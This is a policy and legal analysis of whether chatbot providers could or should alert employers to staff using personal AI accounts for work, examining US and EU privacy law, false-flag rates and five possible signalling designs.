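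OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company uses software to flag chats for threats of violence and trained staff to assess them in context. This would be hard to repeat for work use. People send roughly five billion work messages a week on consumer ChatGPT accounts. If software flagged one in a thousand and each reviewer could assess 1,000 a week, OpenAI would need 5,000 reviewers. They still wouldn't know whether the user's employer, such as a hospital, allowed the use.

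Providers could detect some of what employers miss. Whether they should have to do so depends on whom they would tell and whether that would prevent more harm than it caused.

### Objections, and how far they can be answered

Workers would have good reason to see a duty to detect or signal such use as surveillance, since most messages on consumer accounts have nothing to do with work. Supporters can fairly reply that providers already process every message, so one more automated check adds little if only the user sees the result. That argument fails if the result goes to an employer, who has power over the user's pay and no right to read the private chats on that person's phone.

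Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint about unsafe staffing on her ward. The chat mentions patients, shifts and the hospital, so a classifier would reasonably label it as work, and an alert could lead the hospital to the complaint before she sent it. A law could exempt complaints, but the software would have to recognise them, and few nurses would want to rely on that. Alerts would also discourage harmless uses, because employees can't know in advance which chats will trigger one. According to an article in Lawfare, when Congress passed the main American law on stored communications in 1986, one of its concerns was that weak privacy protection discouraged people from using new communications systems.

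False accusations are another problem, because most flags would be wrong even with a fairly accurate classifier. Providers let users challenge their decisions. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received about 35,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the number appealed. That figure doesn't measure how often bans were wrong, because some wrongly banned users probably never appealed and Anthropic judged its own decisions. Appeals would also be a weaker remedy for false alerts than for wrongful bans, because an account can be restored, but the employer would already have received the alert.

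If a provider wrongly flagged an employee for unsanctioned use, correcting the mistake could reveal the employee's account to the employer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18, and that adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. A wrongly flagged employee would have to prove that the employer allows the use, which would usually mean asking the employer.

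Employers could publish their chatbot policies in a form that providers' software can read. A hospital, for example, could list its permitted accounts in a file on its website. Providers would still have to work out which users work at which hospital. They could ask every user to name their employer, but that would collect personal data about millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and anyone hiding their use could leave the answer blank. Nobody seems to have proposed either measure.

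Providers also have a commercial interest in what they tell employers. OpenAI's privacy policy says it might disclose a personal account to an employer, for example to add the user to the employer's business account, and Anthropic offers its list of such accounts only to Enterprise customers. A compulsory alert could therefore also serve as a sales pitch. Lawmakers could largely solve this by requiring providers to give the information free to any employer that proves it owns the domain. Conversely, a provider that earns advertising revenue from personal accounts may not want to discourage their use.

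Employees who fear an alert might move to a less careful service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 employees use a well-run chatbot. After a reporting duty takes effect, 500 carry on, 400 stop and 100 switch to a service that leaks confidential text ten times as often. If each original user counts as one unit of risk, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500 (500 + 100 × 10), although 400 people have stopped. In this example, the duty would reduce the risk only if the other service leaked less than five times as often as the original. Nobody has measured how many people would switch. A law could cover all the large providers, but not a model that an employee runs on a private computer.

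### What American law lets a provider tell an employer

The Stored Communications Act restricts what certain companies may voluntarily disclose about their users. The main rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2702, treats the contents of communications more strictly than account records.

A provider covered by the Act may not knowingly disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies. For example, it may disclose them with the user's consent, where necessary to protect its own rights or property, or to a government body in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It may also give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime, but a provider required by law to search for something could hardly claim to have found it inadvertently. No exception covers an employer's interest in supervising its staff.

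Providers may disclose account records, including the fact that an account exists, to "any person other than a governmental entity". OpenAI can therefore tell a private hospital about an account opened with the hospital's email address, but it can't tell a county hospital or a state department without the user's consent or another exception. The stricter rule would have applied to the two state-run facilities in Washington. OpenAI could argue that users consent by accepting its terms, but a privacy policy that merely announces a disclosure is weak evidence of consent.

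A provider would probably need the user's consent to alert an employer that an account contains patient data, even if the alert quoted nothing from the chat. American law defines the contents of a communication to include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", and such an alert describes the substance.

| Information about personal accounts | To a private employer | To a government employer |
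|---|---|---|
| Text of the chats | Only with consent or under another exception | Only with consent or under another exception |
| A label based on the text, such as "contains patient data" | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| The existence of a named person's account | Allowed | Only with consent or under another exception |
| The number of accounts on the employer's domain | Allowed | Probably allowed, as it concerns no particular user |

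All this assumes that the Act covers consumer chatbots, which most lawyers who have written about it think it does. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that for over 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. She argues that prompts and answers are therefore the contents of communications too. In Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel of lawyers agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories, electronic communication services and remote computing services. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* names OpenAI among the companies whose disclosures the wider 1986 law governs.

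The federal government seems to agree, since an investigator cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession but admits that the investigator may just have copied standard wording from an earlier application. None of these views is a court ruling.

The Act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider isn't authorised to use them for anything except storage and processing. Consumer chatbot terms often allow training on chats, and OpenAI also personalises advertisements, so a provider might argue that the Act doesn't protect its users' chats. A California appeal court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta in 2024, but the state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling.

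The provider might also claim to be the "intended recipient" of a prompt, who may consent to its disclosure. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites gives this claim some support, since a website is the recipient of whatever a visitor types into it. But a court might well reject the argument, because it would let providers disclose almost any chat to anyone and leave the Act protecting very little.

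Congress could solve the problem by adding an exception for employers, as it did for reports to the child-protection centre. An individual state probably couldn't, because federal law would override a state law that required a forbidden disclosure. The most detailed recent reform proposal, Pell and Salgado's *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), doesn't support a reporting duty. It would set a single warrant requirement for whenever the government demands contents, and clarify that key exceptions permit but don't require providers to disclose information.

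The Act also affects employers who go to court. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* says that lawyers seeking AI chats as evidence will have to deal with the Act. American courts have generally found that it has no exception for civil subpoenas, so a hospital that wants a doctor's chats would usually do better to demand them from the doctor than from OpenAI.

### What European law allows

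European data protection law has no general exception for account records, so a provider needs a legal basis to tell an employer even that an account exists. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has described the company as the data controller for personal accounts, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. The employer is the controller for accounts it supplies. A provider that reports on a personal account therefore needs its own justification for the disclosure and can't simply follow the employer's instructions.

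Consent is a poor legal basis for a provider to tell an employer about an employee's chatbot use, as it is for monitoring at work. The GDPR also lets a controller rely on the legitimate interests of someone else, such as a hospital that wants to protect its patients, unless the user's interests outweigh them. This could justify revealing that an account exists under a work address. It is much less likely to justify reporting what the chats contain. They may include health information about patients or the user, and under the GDPR a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to disclose health data.

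OpenAI has widened its policy on telling employers about accounts opened with work email addresses. Bai (2023) reported in *OpenAI enables transfer of control of non-European accounts to their employer* that OpenAI would start notifying organisations about these accounts, but only outside Europe. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) now also allows it to tell an employer about such an account, though users can object if OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

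The same policy allows OpenAI to share information with third parties, "in compliance with the law", if it decides that a user has broken its terms. A doctor who uploads records without authority may well have broken them. Read broadly, the clause would let OpenAI inform the hospital, but a company's own policy can't create a legal basis under the GDPR.

Parliament or a national legislature could require providers to report unsanctioned use. The requirement would have to be necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to show if most alerts were wrong. A warning shown only to the user would be far less intrusive and might prevent some of the same leaks.

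The EU's ePrivacy Directive also protects the secrecy of communications, but it probably does not cover chats with ChatGPT. It generally forbids anyone but the users from monitoring a communication without consent unless a law authorises it. These rules have applied to messaging apps since the end of 2020, and in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption so that messaging services could keep scanning voluntarily for child abuse images. However, the EU defines such a service as one that lets people exchange information with other people, and a chat with ChatGPT normally reaches no other person. A prompt may not be a "communication" under American securities rules for much the same reason. Messages that users send each other through a chatbot app could be covered by the directive.

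The EU's Digital Services Act could be a further obstacle. It forbids member states from requiring online intermediaries to monitor everything they transmit or store. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers ordinary chatbot conversations. If it does, a law requiring providers to search all of them for signs of unsanctioned work would probably conflict with this ban. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports under the Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes proactive detection and user reports for "services within the scope of the DSA", and OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers the company's Irish subsidiary.

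### What other companies have to report

Banks are the obvious comparison. An American bank must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more to the Treasury within 30 days of detecting it. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. Banks face penalties for missed reports but hardly any for needless ones, so they report a great deal. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

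If chatbot providers had to report users the way banks report customers, they would probably report too much, as banks do, and they would know less about the people they reported. Banks must verify who their customers are and often ask about their jobs and where their money comes from, while OpenAI doesn't usually know where a user works. Bank reports also concern suspected crimes and go to the state, whereas an employer's chatbot policy is a private rule. An employee secretly reported for breaching it would have no chance to explain.

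The American rule on child abuse images is narrower. Online providers must report apparent abuse material once they know about it, but the law doesn't require them to look for it, and most scanning is voluntary. Lawmakers could treat chatbots the same way, requiring a provider to act on a reported leak but not to search every conversation. A hospital that reported a leak could then expect the provider to preserve or delete the chat, whichever the law required.

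AI companies already face this question over threats of violence. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. They allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. The claims are untested, and no court has applied such a duty to warn to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has also refused to hand over the shooter's chats, as quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

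OpenAI's stated policy since April 2026 is to notify the police when chats indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Constantin reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of that year and plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027. A Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

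Even if British Columbia wins, the ruling would be about a threat to people's lives, whereas a doctor who pastes a discharge letter into a chatbot is usually trying to help the patient. The police referrals also fit the American exception for emergencies, but a report to an employer doesn't fit any exception. None of these examples involves a company reporting an adult to an employer for breaking a workplace rule.

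### Five designs for a signal

| Design | Benefit | Privacy cost | Feasibility | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice shown only to the user | Could stop accidental leaks; employer learns nothing | Low | High | Warnings that employers run; OpenAI's child-safety messages |
| Counts for the owner of an email domain | Shows where staff may need an approved tool | Low, if small counts are hidden | High for work addresses, none for private ones | Dropbox's counts; Anthropic's list for Enterprise customers |
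| Sector statistics for regulators | Would fill the largest gap in the evidence | Low, with safeguards | Moderate | Usage statistics that OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntarily |
| Incident reports without names | Could reveal leaks that nobody reported | Moderate | Low to moderate | Reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act |
| Alerts naming individuals | Employer could act quickly | Very high | Low | Police referrals; alerts to parents |

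Nobody appears to have proposed making any of these measures a legal duty to address unsanctioned work use. Existing practices show that parts of each are technically possible.

A notice to the user avoids most of the objections. When a doctor pastes in a letter with a patient's name, ChatGPT could display a warning that the text seems to contain patient information and that a personal account may not be covered by the hospital's contract. OpenAI doesn't need to know the hospital's policy to do this, and the user can dismiss a false alarm with one click. The provider may even know something the doctor has overlooked. In ChatGPT for Clinicians, for example, OpenAI can check whether the user has signed the agreement needed for patient information.

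OpenAI has recently introduced messages of this general kind for a much more serious problem. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. A notice about patient data would probably most influence people who hadn't thought about the rules. It would do little to stop those who knowingly break them, as many in PagerDuty's survey did, and people soon learn to click past a warning they see every day. If the provider kept a record of the warning, a court could use it as evidence that the employee knew the risk, as the Alabama judge used Butler Snow's warnings against its partner.

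Providers can count the accounts registered under an employer's email domain without access to the chats. A hospital that learned of 400 personal accounts under its domain would have a strong reason to provide an approved tool. The count would not show what people use the accounts for, and at a university it would include students. Small counts can also identify people. In a practice with four doctors, a count of four reveals that all of them have accounts, and if a hospital's count drops from 12 to 11 the week after somebody leaves, colleagues can easily guess whose account has gone. Providers could prevent most of this by rounding to the nearest ten and withholding counts below ten. Small practices would then get no information, although they are the least likely to have an IT department that could find out for itself.

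Statistics for regulators could be useful even though individual flags are unreliable, because known errors can be subtracted from a total. In the earlier example, a classifier caught 95% of rule-breakers and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, so it flagged 6.8% of users in all. A statistician who knew both rates could recover the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

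(0.068 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02

The 2% estimate is correct even though most of the individual flags were wrong, but it depends heavily on knowing the classifier's error rates. If the classifier flagged 6% of innocent users, the same data would give an estimate of 0.9%, and if it flagged 4%, the estimate would be 3.1%. A regulator would need a test on many more conversations than the 149 that OpenAI's researchers used, with separate results for each profession.

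A reporting requirement would have to cover something providers can observe. They can't count breaches of employers' policies, but OpenAI could estimate how many verified clinicians enter patient details without having signed the necessary agreement. American and European law probably both allow such figures if they are truly anonymous, and OpenAI's policies permit it to share aggregate data with third parties. The figures would also include use on private phones.

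An incident report would describe one event, such as a consumer account receiving a spreadsheet with health details of 2,000 people. If the authorities in New South Wales had received one in March 2025, they might have started looking for the source months earlier. But a report that leaves out the employee's name may still violate the Stored Communications Act, which protects contents whether or not the provider names the user. The report would also have to identify the employer so that someone could warn the people in the file, and the employer could then probably find the employee from its own records. A regulator that received thousands of reports, each about a single leaked letter, would be unlikely to investigate many of them. A minimum number of people affected would help, perhaps the 500 that the US health department uses for its public list of breaches, but it would exclude the small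 leaks that most often go unnoticed.

Alerts that name employees would give an employer the most to act on but would also do the most damage when wrong. Each alert about patient data could also start the period in which the employer must legally notify regulators or patients, so hospitals would have to investigate many false alarms quickly.

A milder version could work like OpenAI's alerts to parents. Parents and teenagers first link their accounts, and if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress, it may notify the parents without showing them the conversation. An employee could similarly agree to link a personal account to the employer, who would hear only about suspected leaks of patient data. This would be easier to reconcile with American law, but European regulators would still doubt that the employee had agreed freely. It would also miss the employees it was meant to find, because those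 hiding their chatbot use have no reason to link their accounts, and those willing to link them could just use the managed account.
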